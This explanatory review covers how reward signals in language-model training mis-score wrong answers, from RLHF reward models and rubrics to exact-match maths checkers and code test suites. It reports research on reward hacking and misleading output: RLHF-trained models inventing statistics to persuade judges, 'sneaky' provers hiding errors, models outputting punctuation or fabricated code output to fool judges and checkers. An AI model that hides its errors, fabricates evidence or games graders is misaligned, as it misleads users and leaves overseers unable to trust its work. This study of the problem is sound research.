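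The model's confidence in its reply was a poor guide to which errors were near misses. Confidence was higher for a near miss than for another wrong answer in 49% to 66% of comparisons, where guessing gives 50%. Withholding low-confidence answers would therefore also discard many that the model could get right if given a list of options that included the correct one.

### Wrong answers that repeat

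A contract says that a distributor must report unauthorized use of the Trademarks, which another clause defines as only the names listed in Exhibit A. The reporting requirement therefore doesn't cover a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list, though in ordinary English it probably would. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, found that GPT-5.6-terra was wrong about whether the requirement covered the similar name when it wasn't given the definition, and right when it was.

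They also invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group and wrote multiple-choice questions about them. Without the definitions, OpenAI's GPT-6-astra got 36.5% of the questions about redefined common words wrong, 12.7% of those about invented words, and 4.2% of those about words in their usual sense. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 44.2%, 25.3% and 14.8% wrong. Unlike a redefined common word, an invented word is recognizably unfamiliar.

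These errors would often pass a check like the one Kalai and colleagues used, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of 761 questions wrong, and it repeated the same wrong answer to 93 of them in all ten further attempts. A majority vote still gave a wrong answer to 142. A second model isn't a dependable check either, because DeepSeek also got wrong 78% of the questions that GPT-6-astra got wrong.

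Stated confidence was no better at identifying wrong answers. For redefined common words, DeepSeek's confidence was lower on a wrong answer than on a right one in only 46% of comparisons, slightly worse than chance. Disagreement among the ten attempts reached 56% on the same measure. The word already has a common meaning, and nothing in the passage shows that the contract uses a different one, so the model isn't unsure.

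### When "I don't know" leads to the right answer

Abstaining by itself replaces a wrong answer with no answer. It can also lead to a right answer if the model's uncertainty triggers a step that supplies the missing information.

The new information generally has to come from outside the model. Wu and Xiao gave DeepSeek V4 Flash the source's definition for each of their 761 questions, and its accuracy rose from 69.9% to 96.6%. When the model wrote its own explanation of the word first, accuracy reached only 70.8%, because the explanation fixed 86 errors but caused 79 new ones. A second attempt without new information also helps little with obscure facts. Kalai and colleagues told their four models to always answer, and letting each model choose the better of two attempts raised its accuracy by only one or two percentage points.

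A model also has to doubt the answers it is likely to get wrong. Wu and Xiao didn't let their models abstain or search, so they couldn't measure how often a model would ask for a definition it needed. Their test of Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that reports its own confidence, suggests that it would often fail to ask. On contract questions, Jev's confidence was a much less reliable guide to its errors when a definition was missing. It picked out the errors in 64% of comparisons without a definition and 87% with one.

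Looking up every defined term in a contract is therefore safer than waiting for the model to express uncertainty. However, giving GPT-5.6-terra the contract's definitions raised its accuracy on 1,500 questions only from 78.7% to 84.0%. The definitions fixed 163 of its 320 errors but turned 83 right answers into wrong ones. Some definitions refer to other parts of the contract, and in one case the answer depended on a redacted exhibit. Some of the remaining errors may be in the answer key, which a language model drafted. Two other models checked a sample of 20 contract questions against the sources and agreed with the key on only 13.

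## Human approval and persuasive wrong answers

Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key, so developers rely on preference training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model, called the reward model, learns from people's choices how to score answers.

### How a reward model learns from choices

The Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between the scores of two answers, r_A and r_B, into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

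P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The formula gives an answer a 50% probability of being preferred when the two scores are equal, 73% when it leads by 1 and 88% when it leads by 2. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the rater's choice. If many raters compare the same two answers, A and B, the loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by ln(A's wins / B's wins).

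Suppose answer A is correct but plainly written, while answer B is more fluent but contains a subtle error. Raters choose B when they miss the error, which happens 40% of the time, and choose A otherwise. A's lead in log-odds is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

The correct answer can easily lose that lead. If raters who notice the error still choose the fluent answer one time in five, perhaps because the error looks minor, B wins 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 52% of the comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists a preference for fluent wrong answers among the common faults in such data and recommends fact-checking and expert raters.

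Even when the correct answer scores highest, the scores reward hiding a mistake. If raters miss an obvious error only 5% of the time, an answer with that error trails A by ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. Replacing the obvious error with the subtle one gains 2.54 points, and correcting the subtle one gains another 0.41. A model that can't find the right answer can therefore get 86% of the possible improvement by making its error harder to see.

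The reward model can also be less accurate than its raters. Suppose that in half of all pairs, the fluent answer has the subtle error and raters choose it 40% of the time. In the other half, both answers are correct and raters always choose the fluent one. The fluent answer then wins 70% of comparisons overall. A reward model that can detect fluency but not the error will score the fluent answer 0.85 higher in every pair, including those where most raters rejected it.

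Raters' choices are not very stable either. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's stated preferences between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Wu also corrupted the labels used to train reward models. The reward signal halved once a sixth to a third of the labels were wrong, but accuracy on pairs, the usual measure of quality, hardly changed, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would miss the damage.

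### Higher approval without higher accuracy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how such training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), affects human judges. It used two small models with about 7 billion parameters each.

The first task was to answer questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes, with the passage in front of them, to decide which answer was right. The researchers trained one version of the model with a reward model built from people's judgements of such arguments, and another with a general reward model built from votes on ChatbotArena, a website where users compare chatbots.

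The second task was to write Python programs. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. The researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model for this task, so they imitated the raters instead. In a pilot study, raters had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. It counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem, about 34 on average.

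Training barely changed how often the models were right, but approval rose in all three set-ups. The false-pass rates below cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Set-up | Rise in approval | Judges' errors, before → after | False passes, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
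| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The judges were no less careful with the trained models. They used the full three minutes on the passages in both cases and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540).

Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and end up supporting the other, or cite made-up evidence unrelated to the question. After training, the arguments supported one option throughout, and the made-up evidence fitted the conclusion. One judge accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had invented.

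Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test a judge wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all three to five of the judge's tests. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled conditions, and were less likely to contain the mistakes judges look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the judge tried but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

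When the researchers also trained models with the true standard as the reward, accuracy improved and false passes rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused most of the problem.

Probing the model's activations did little better than guessing at finding the bad programs. The same method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

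### Was the training realistic?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the language model had been trained on passages cut to about 480 tokens. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage. Neither the language model nor the reward models could reliably identify the right answer, so training could improve little except how convincing the argument sounded.

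They then repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had gone from about 52% to about 50%, which is chance. When they used the newer model without giving both models the full passage, accuracy stayed close to chance. Most of the gain therefore came from access to the passage.

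This criticism seriously weakens the claim that ordinary preference training has such large effects, but Chandna and colleagues retrained only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the tests with human judges. They also found that roughly a third of the programming problem descriptions had been cut short and that answers were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but they didn't test how much this mattered.

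The original study's first author told Chandna and colleagues that leaving out the passage followed earlier work, in which human judges couldn't read the whole story either. They reply that those judges had other help, such as verified quotations. They also say the paper never mentions the omission, although a table in its appendix lists the task-specific reward model's inputs without the passage.

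The original study is still good evidence that a model can learn to persuade people when its reward doesn't depend on the facts. It is still unclear how much this happens when the reward model can check the facts. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only two kinds of task and didn't compare judges of different ability.

*RLHS* (2025) describes a similar problem in shopping advice, with a language model playing the customer. An adviser trained on immediate feedback told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two products had it, when neither did. *RLHS* proposes collecting feedback after the simulated customer has learned more about the outcome of the choice. Later feedback can expose a false claim about a screen, but a wrong year in a reference may never cause a problem the reader notices.

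### Training solutions to be easy to check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to make errors easier to see. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths, rewarding only correct final answers. The model became more accurate, but people given 45 seconds to check a solution became worse at judging whether it was correct.

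They then trained the model, called the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round, the verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using the Bradley–Terry formula. The prover then trained in two roles, a "helpful" one that required correct solutions with high verifier scores and a "sneaky" one that required incorrect solutions with high scores. Solutions that scored at or below their group's average received a reward of −1. Those above it received a reward equal to their margin over the average if their correctness fitted the role, and the negative of that margin if it didn't. The next verifier also trained on the new solutions, so it learned from wrong answers that the previous verifier had scored highly.

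Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and people became better at judging its solutions. By the end, people judged its solutions as well as they judged those of the original model, which was much less accurate. But according to Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, the study's prover was right only about 60% of the time, compared with 80% for the model trained on correctness alone.

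The size of the verifier also mattered. Training worked when the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable with much smaller verifiers. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to check.

Some errors still went undetected. The sneaky prover learned to confine its mistakes to one small part of a solution. For example, it would turn a sentence of the problem into the wrong equation and then solve that equation correctly. People became worse at spotting these errors over the rounds, though this comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The method also needs problems with known answers, and Kirchner and colleagues tested it on only one fairly easy set.

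Kim and Lee avoid most of the loss in accuracy by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it. On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translated solutions were right for 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the earlier method. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it also kept nearly all the wrong answers. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

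### Help for raters

Another approach gives raters a list of possible faults. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that writes critiques of code. For most of the training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs and then rated critiques by how well they identified those bugs.

CriticGPT caught more inserted bugs than contractors who typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. For errors that models had made themselves, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

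The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. In 24% of the cases where it reported a problem, a person who read the critique found a fault serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating of "flawless" answers that much only 6% of the time. The comparison favours the critic because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, but it still shows that raters had been approving faulty answers.

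CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false alarms. McAleese and colleagues tested mostly short programs and didn't study bugs spread over many lines, which are harder to point to in a comment. They also didn't train a model on the improved ratings to see whether its answers got better.

Help can also make raters less accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and the majority vote of human raters judged 80.6% correctly. People did better than the fact-checker on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, so using the human judgments for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Showing the raters the fact-checker's search results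 and selected quotations raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

Showing raters the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict as well as its evidence helped them when the verdict was right, but made them less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. With only the evidence, individual raters were right 79.3% of the time when the fact-checker was right and 64.0% when it was wrong, compared with 71.3% and 61.5% without help. A typical rater therefore still missed more than a third of the fact-checker's errors on these hard sentences. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and the full output, with verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

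*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar weakness on 122 questions that a model was unsure about. One form of help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but made no significant difference when it was wrong. People who saw the model's wrong answers adopted them more than half the time.

### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric replaces one overall judgement with a list of criteria, each with a weight. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reward as

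R = (weights of good features present + weights of bad features absent) / (sum of all weights)

where every weight counts as positive. Suppose a rubric for a reference gives 5 points for naming a real paper, 3 for the right year and 2 for not inventing a co-author. A reference with only the year wrong scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. If the model's other attempts average 0.4, training will make this near miss more likely.

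*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that exact match is a rubric with a single criterion. A longer rubric can reward qualities that no answer key covers, but it brings back partial credit. For example, an answer with the wrong year can still earn credit for meeting the other criteria. Giving the year more weight reduces this credit, and giving no reward unless the year is right removes it, but only for errors in the year.

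Rubrics can also catch errors that a check of the final answer misses. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes maths rubrics that penalize unsound steps even when the result is right. It also cites a study in which combining automatic checks on closed problems with rubrics on open-ended questions worked better than either alone.

Another language model usually judges whether an answer meets each criterion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) therefore has a program check the criteria that have an exact target, such as a particular time, and uses the model only for questions of meaning. If the rubric includes a criterion for the time, an answer with the wrong time fails that criterion however fluent it is.

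## Maths questions rewarded by matching the answer

Every question in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, has a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer. A program can grade these questions by exact match, without a rater who might be misled by a fluent wrong answer.

The Chinese company DeepSeek describes training on such questions in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its model R1-Zero wrote 16 solutions to each maths question and put the final answer in a set place, such as a box. A program compared that answer with the answer key. The model earned one reward for a right answer and another, with equal weight, for marking off its reasoning in the required format, but none for the quality of the reasoning.

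Training ran for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek did not use a reward model for these tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit one during large-scale training.

### Scoring a solution against its group

A solution's effect on training depends on how it compares with the other solutions to the same question:

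advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes every token of a solution more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. All the tokens share one advantage, so a false step also becomes more probable if the solution happens to end in the right answer.

These are the advantages in some groups of eight solutions, where an exact answer earns 1 and nonsense earns 0:

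| Group | Reward for a near miss | Exact answer | Near miss | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 exact, 6 near misses | 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | – |
| 8 near misses | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 6 near misses, 2 nonsense | 0.9 | – | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 1 exact, 7 near misses | 0.9 | +2.65 | −0.38 | – |
| 1 exact, 5 near misses, 2 nonsense | 0.9 | +0.78 | +0.53 | −1.73 |
| 1 exact, 5 near misses, 2 nonsense | 0.1 | +2.62 | −0.28 | −0.60 |

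In the first group, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each exact answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73. In the second, all the rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from it.

Partial credit gives the third group a signal, but the signal favours near misses. Reducing the credit from 0.9 to 0.1 wouldn't change this, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference and near misses still get an advantage of +0.58. A variant called Dr. GRPO, which Gupta and Joshi describe in their survey, leaves out this division, so the advantage would be 0.225 with a credit of 0.9 and 0.025 with a credit of 0.1.

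In the fourth group, the exact answer scores only 0.1 more than the near misses, but the division widens this gap, so the advantages are the same as if near misses had earned no credit.

The size of the credit matters in mixed groups like the last two. Training reinforces a near miss whenever its credit is above the group's average. In this group, that happens with any credit above one third. With a credit of 0.9, the five near misses together get more than three times as much reinforcement as the exact answer.

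Partial credit is therefore most useful when a model almost never gets the exact answer, since it would otherwise learn nothing from most groups. Once exact answers appear, training keeps reinforcing approximations too if the partial credit is large, but soon starts to discourage approximations if it is small.

### Partial credit in practice

Verma (2026) recommends much the same order in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of training on one or a few GPUs. Verma advises developers to train on worked examples first, give partial credit if the reward stays at zero, and make the other rewards depend on a correct answer if the model starts to exploit them. In one of Verma's runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

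Jha and Kumar (2026), in *CADENCE*, gave partial credit to a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters that was learning from a larger one. A wrong numerical answer earned

credit = 0.10 / (1 + |answer − key| / max(|key|, 1))

while a right one earned between about 0.34 and 0.45, depending on how many of the four attempts agreed. If the key is 85,225, an answer of 85,125 earns almost the full 0.10. An answer of 0 earns 0.05, which is generous for an answer that need not involve any calculation.

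Without the partial credit, accuracy on grade-school word problems dropped from 69.8% to 66.3%, even though only about 6% of all solutions had earned a noticeable amount of credit for being close. However, the larger model also guided the small one on every token, so the small model had other ways to get from a near miss to the exact answer.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion after training models to recover from a subtle error planted in their reasoning. A reward of 1 for an exactly correct final answer and −1 for anything else worked better than partial credit from a model that judged the earlier steps.

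### Full marks for answers within a tolerance

A checker that accepts rounded answers gives a near miss the same reward as an exact answer. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects training, using two small models and sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 = 79.637. With an exact checker, both models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

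The researchers then switched to checkers that accepted any answer within a relative error of either 10% or 100%. A tolerance of 10% passes everything from 71.7 to 87.6. By about step 50 of 500, nearly every wrong answer was close enough to pass. Almost all the rewards in a group were then equal, so the model had little to learn from, and accuracy levelled off below what exact grading had achieved.

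In the next test, the checker accepted only half the original range, either the half above the right answer or the half below it. This checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models ended up less accurate, especially the Olmo model. The likely reason is that a one-sided range teaches a model to overestimate or underestimate. The false-pass rate before training was therefore a poor predictor of how much the checker would harm accuracy.

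The checker Xin audited has a tolerance of one part in 10,000, which is a thousand times stricter than the 10% version. But it would still accept many wrong answers when the numbers are large. The wrong 13-digit sum in the addition study by Wen, Zhu and colleagues would pass, because it was off by less than one part in ten million. Whether such a narrow tolerance stalls training presumably depends on how many of a model's errors fall within it.

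### Right answers that the checker rejects

When checkers based on fixed rules make mistakes, they usually reject right answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three of these checkers on questions from four maths datasets. More than 99% of the answers they passed were right, but they rejected 14% of right answers on average and up to 22% on a harder dataset. A rule may fail to match 3 hours with 180 minutes, or an angle of 90° with 0.5π. The checkers also rejected more right answers from stronger models, which can solve questions whose answers are harder to compare.

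Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined 226,000 solutions that one rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were right. This is a share of the rejected solutions, so it isn't the false-fail rate. The most common cause of these wrong rejections was ordinary words in the answer or the key. Early in training, the checker rejected all eight attempts at half of the questions, but only 35% of the questions had no right attempt. The model therefore learned nothing from the other 15% of questions, which it had solved.

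Even a reward that credits equivalent answers can discourage some of them. *MC-GRPO* (2026) gives 2 points for an answer that matches the key exactly and 1.5 for one that is numerically equal but written differently. If all eight answers in a group are right but only one matches the key exactly, the other seven get an advantage of −0.38, the same as the near misses in the fourth group of the table.

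Wrongly rejecting correct answers tends to slow training without stopping it, because a model can learn to avoid what triggers the rejections. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues had the checker reject every answer in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the Olmo model learned to fool the language detector by adding repetitive English words. Both then got better at the maths questions, though later than usual.

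### How much error training can tolerate

For errors that occur at random, a single number describes how much of the training signal is left:

J = 1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate

A right answer earns the reward with probability 1 minus the false-fail rate, and a wrong answer earns it with probability equal to the false-pass rate. J is the first probability minus the second. Training should improve the model if J is positive, make no progress if J is zero, and make the model worse if J is negative.

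In the MATH-500 comparison at the start, the rule-based checker has a J of 0.90 and the language model has a J of 0.50.

Models can learn from a weak reward signal. In one experiment covered by Gupta and Joshi, flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions (J = 0.2) lowered a Qwen model's final accuracy on MATH-500 only from 75.9% to 72.0%. But a Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped, so J doesn't fully predict the outcome. False passes also do more harm than false fails at the same J.

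J is less informative when a model can learn to trigger the error. Egashira and colleagues tried a checker that passed any solution containing the word "Certainly". The model began its solutions with the word but mostly kept working through the sums, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under exact grading. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6% because the model had learned to write code that it couldn't run and then make up the output. In one case it gave −33.054 for a sum that equals 79.637.

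Using an exact checker at every tenth step mostly prevented the levelling off. Preventing collapse took an exact check at every second step.

### Judges that accept empty answers

Many answers are too varied for fixed rules to check. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that using a strong language model as the checker matters more as answers get harder to verify.

Huang and colleagues combined the two approaches by having a small language model re-examine only the answers that the rules had rejected. Training with this hybrid checker raised average accuracy on six benchmarks to 57.3%, compared with 55.0% for rules alone, and took about a quarter longer.

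They then trained the small model to judge answers. On a fixed set of examples, it recognized 62% of the right answers that the rules had missed, up from 49%. But it did worse than the untrained version as a source of rewards. After about 450 training steps, the reward rose sharply while the share of right answers, as estimated by GPT-4o, fell. The model being trained had learned to output a single bracket or a long string of gibberish, which the judge accepted. A different judge, which gives a verdict without first writing out any reasoning, did not have this problem.

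Larger judges can make the same mistake. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o accepted replies containing only punctuation up to 35% of the time. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which 94% of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", because the judge tended to accept them as correct. These replies are nowhere near the right answer, so a judge that rejects nearly right answers may still accept them.

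### When the key is wrong

Even a perfect comparison gives the wrong reward if the stored answer is wrong. A wrong stored answer does the most harm in training when it matches a mistake the model tends to make, because the mistake is then rewarded and the right answer scores 0.

One study in the survey by Gupta and Joshi created such keys from a model's own wrong answers. Replacing 10% of the keys lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks by 1.5 percentage points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8. Adjusting the training for the error rate didn't help, even when the true rate was known. Only rechecking the keys helped. It also showed that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were right, and had been marked wrong because the original keys were incomplete or the comparison had failed.

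### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, use this to illustrate one of six ways in which a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on final answers alone, and four people then examined its solutions:

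| Fault | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a condition | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Generalizing from a few cases | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming the rule for all n | 21 |
| "Miracle step" | Writing the correct x = 1003 after confused working | 21 |
| Unproved assumption | Assuming that the largest triangle is equilateral | 18 |
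| Error that doesn't matter | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

The miracle steps may come from remembered answers. When the researchers made the model answer without working, the right answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other faults. Random guessing can't explain this on AIME questions, where 64 different guesses would include the answer only 6.4% of the time. The model may have seen the questions and their answers in pretraining, though the researchers had no direct evidence of that.

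They also tested other models on 32 problems where the small model's right answers had all come from faulty reasoning. GPT-5's reasoning was faulty in 4 of its 29 right answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 8 of 27, Claude Sonnet 4's in 11 of 26 and o4-mini's in 12 of 25. These models are from 2025. The rates should be lower on ordinary questions, because the researchers chose problems that tend to produce such faults.

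Answer matching gives full marks to solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. *FAPO* (2025) tracked these solutions while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that their share stayed at about 30% even as accuracy rose. It argues that rewarding them helps at first, since a model often learns to reach the right answer before it learns to justify it, but later reinforces unreliable reasoning.

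Mang and colleagues replaced the right-or-wrong reward with a score for the whole solution, based on a rubric written for each problem. This reduced miracle steps by 71%. They also gave the models up to 1,024 attempts at each 2024 AIME problem and counted only solutions with sound reasoning. The model trained on final answers solved 26.7% of the problems by this standard, and the model trained with rubrics solved 62.6%. (Grading each step of a written proof takes this idea further.)

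### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training teaches a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Most of the evidence comes from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model gets one question right in 20% of attempts and a second in 2%. Its average score on a single attempt is 11%, but with 256 attempts it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, the single-attempt score rises to 45%, while pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

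Researchers have seen this pattern in real models. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites an earlier study which found that standard training often improves the first attempt but leaves pass@k at large k unchanged or lowers it. The group formula may explain this, because a question gives no signal when every attempt fails. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a proof that no method of this family can make progress if the original model never produces a right answer.

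Some experiments suggest that a reward can bring out what a model already knows without tracking correctness. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) rewarded only the layout of a solution. For about 15 steps, accuracy rose as much as with a reward for right answers, then hardly improved. More surprisingly, Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for rewarding correct answers.

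The random rewards did little for Llama and Olmo models, or made them worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test. It could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while a Llama model completed 3.8%. Other researchers instead point to how the training algorithm limits each update, or to the strength of the model, and the question is still open. In any case, a gain by this Qwen model on an old benchmark is weak evidence that a reward taught it any mathematics.

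The case that training creates new abilities rests on combining skills. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training improves simple steps the model can already perform, which lets it build longer solutions that it never produced before. If a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right 30% of the time, it solves the problem about once in 170,000 attempts, so a practical test would find no successes. At 90% per step, it succeeds 35% of the time. The model has only become more reliable at each step, but in practice it can now solve a new kind of problem.

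This also offers a way around the lack of signal on hard questions, because the model can learn the steps on easier ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that training with a curriculum can extend what a model can solve, but *What RL Brings to Reasoning* still describes the dispute as open in October 2026.

Pass@k is a doubtful measure of ability when only the final answer counts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. If an untrained model catches up with a trained one after a thousand attempts, part of its score may therefore be luck. Mang and colleagues also checked the reasoning, which makes the comparison much more meaningful.

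### Predicting quantities, where closeness is the goal

A reward for exact matches would make little sense for a forecast of how many bicycles people will rent tomorrow. Nobody can know the number in advance, and if it turns out to be 100, a forecast of 101 is nearly as useful as a forecast of 100.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token-level Supervision*, use reinforcement learning for predictions of this kind. Their model writes a number token by token, as a language model does, and gets a reward only when the number is complete:

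reward = −(predicted value − true value)²

If the reward is the negative squared error, a prediction of 101 for a true value of 100 earns −1 and a prediction of 200 earns −10,000, though the values are often rescaled first. Both predictions have a single digit that is off by one, so the single-digit losses discussed with multiplication don't distinguish between them.

The group formula works well with this reward because the standard for a good prediction rises as the model improves. Suppose four predictions for a true value of 100 are 99, 101, 110 and 200. The first two get an advantage of +0.58, the third +0.56 and the last −1.73, so training mainly discourages the wild guess. Once such guesses disappear, a group might contain 99, 101, 101 and 110. Now 110 gets −1.73 and the others +0.58. A checker with a fixed tolerance, by contrast, gives no training signal once all the model's answers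 are within the accepted range.

Chen and colleagues trained their models with the ordinary next-token loss, then with reinforcement learning. They tested this on 100 tabular datasets, including one on bicycle rentals, and on predicting measurements of computer code. Their method was consistently more accurate than the digit-by-digit losses and than conventional networks that output a number directly.

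## Computer code that passes its tests but is wrong

A maths answer is a single value, so a checker can compare it with a stored one. A program has to give the right output for every input it might receive, and there are usually far too many to try. A test suite runs the program on a few of these inputs and compares each output with the expected one. The specification states what the program should do for every input, including those nobody tested.

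ChatGPT once wrote a function that should take two lists and return the numbers they share, in ascending order and without repeats. The task comes from HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python problems, and Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, use the function to show how a wrong program can pass. Slightly simplified, it reads:

```
def common(a, b):
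    shared = sorted(set(a) & set(b))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The second line finds the shared numbers and sorts them. The third turns them into a set, apparently to remove duplicates that are already gone, and a Python set doesn't keep its contents in order.

| Lists | Correct output | Function's output |
|---|---|---|
| [4, 3, 2, 8] and [] | [] | [] |
| [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2] | [2, 3] | [2, 3] |
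| [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4] | [2, 3, 4] | [2, 3, 4] |
| [6, 8, 1] and [6, 8, 1] | [1, 6, 8] | [8, 1, 6] |

The first three rows are HumanEval tests, and the function passes them by luck. The standard version of Python orders the whole numbers in a small set by their remainder after division by 8. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 therefore come out in order, but 8 has a remainder of 0 and comes out first.

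If a fault affects a share f of all inputs, and the tests are random and independent, the chance that n tests all miss it is

(1 − f)ⁿ

A fault that affects 1% of inputs gets past 10 random tests about 90% of the time, and past 764 random tests only about once in 2,000 times. But people rarely write random tests. They tend to write short, tidy examples, so even a large number of tests can miss a fault that appears only on unusual inputs.

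### How added tests lowered the scores

HumanEval had an average of 9.6 tests per problem. Liu and colleagues built a system called EvalPlus that raised this to 764. For each problem, ChatGPT was given a correct solution and wrote about 30 inputs. A program then produced up to about 1,000 more by making small changes to these inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. EvalPlus ran the model's program and a reference program on every input, and failed the model's program if the outputs differed.

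On the larger test suite, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so 20 of the 145 programs that had passed the original tests were wrong. ChatGPT's score fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. The open model WizardCoder-CodeLlama had tied with ChatGPT on the original tests but scored slightly higher on the larger suite, at 64.6%. All these models are now obsolete, and the problems would be easy for the best current ones.

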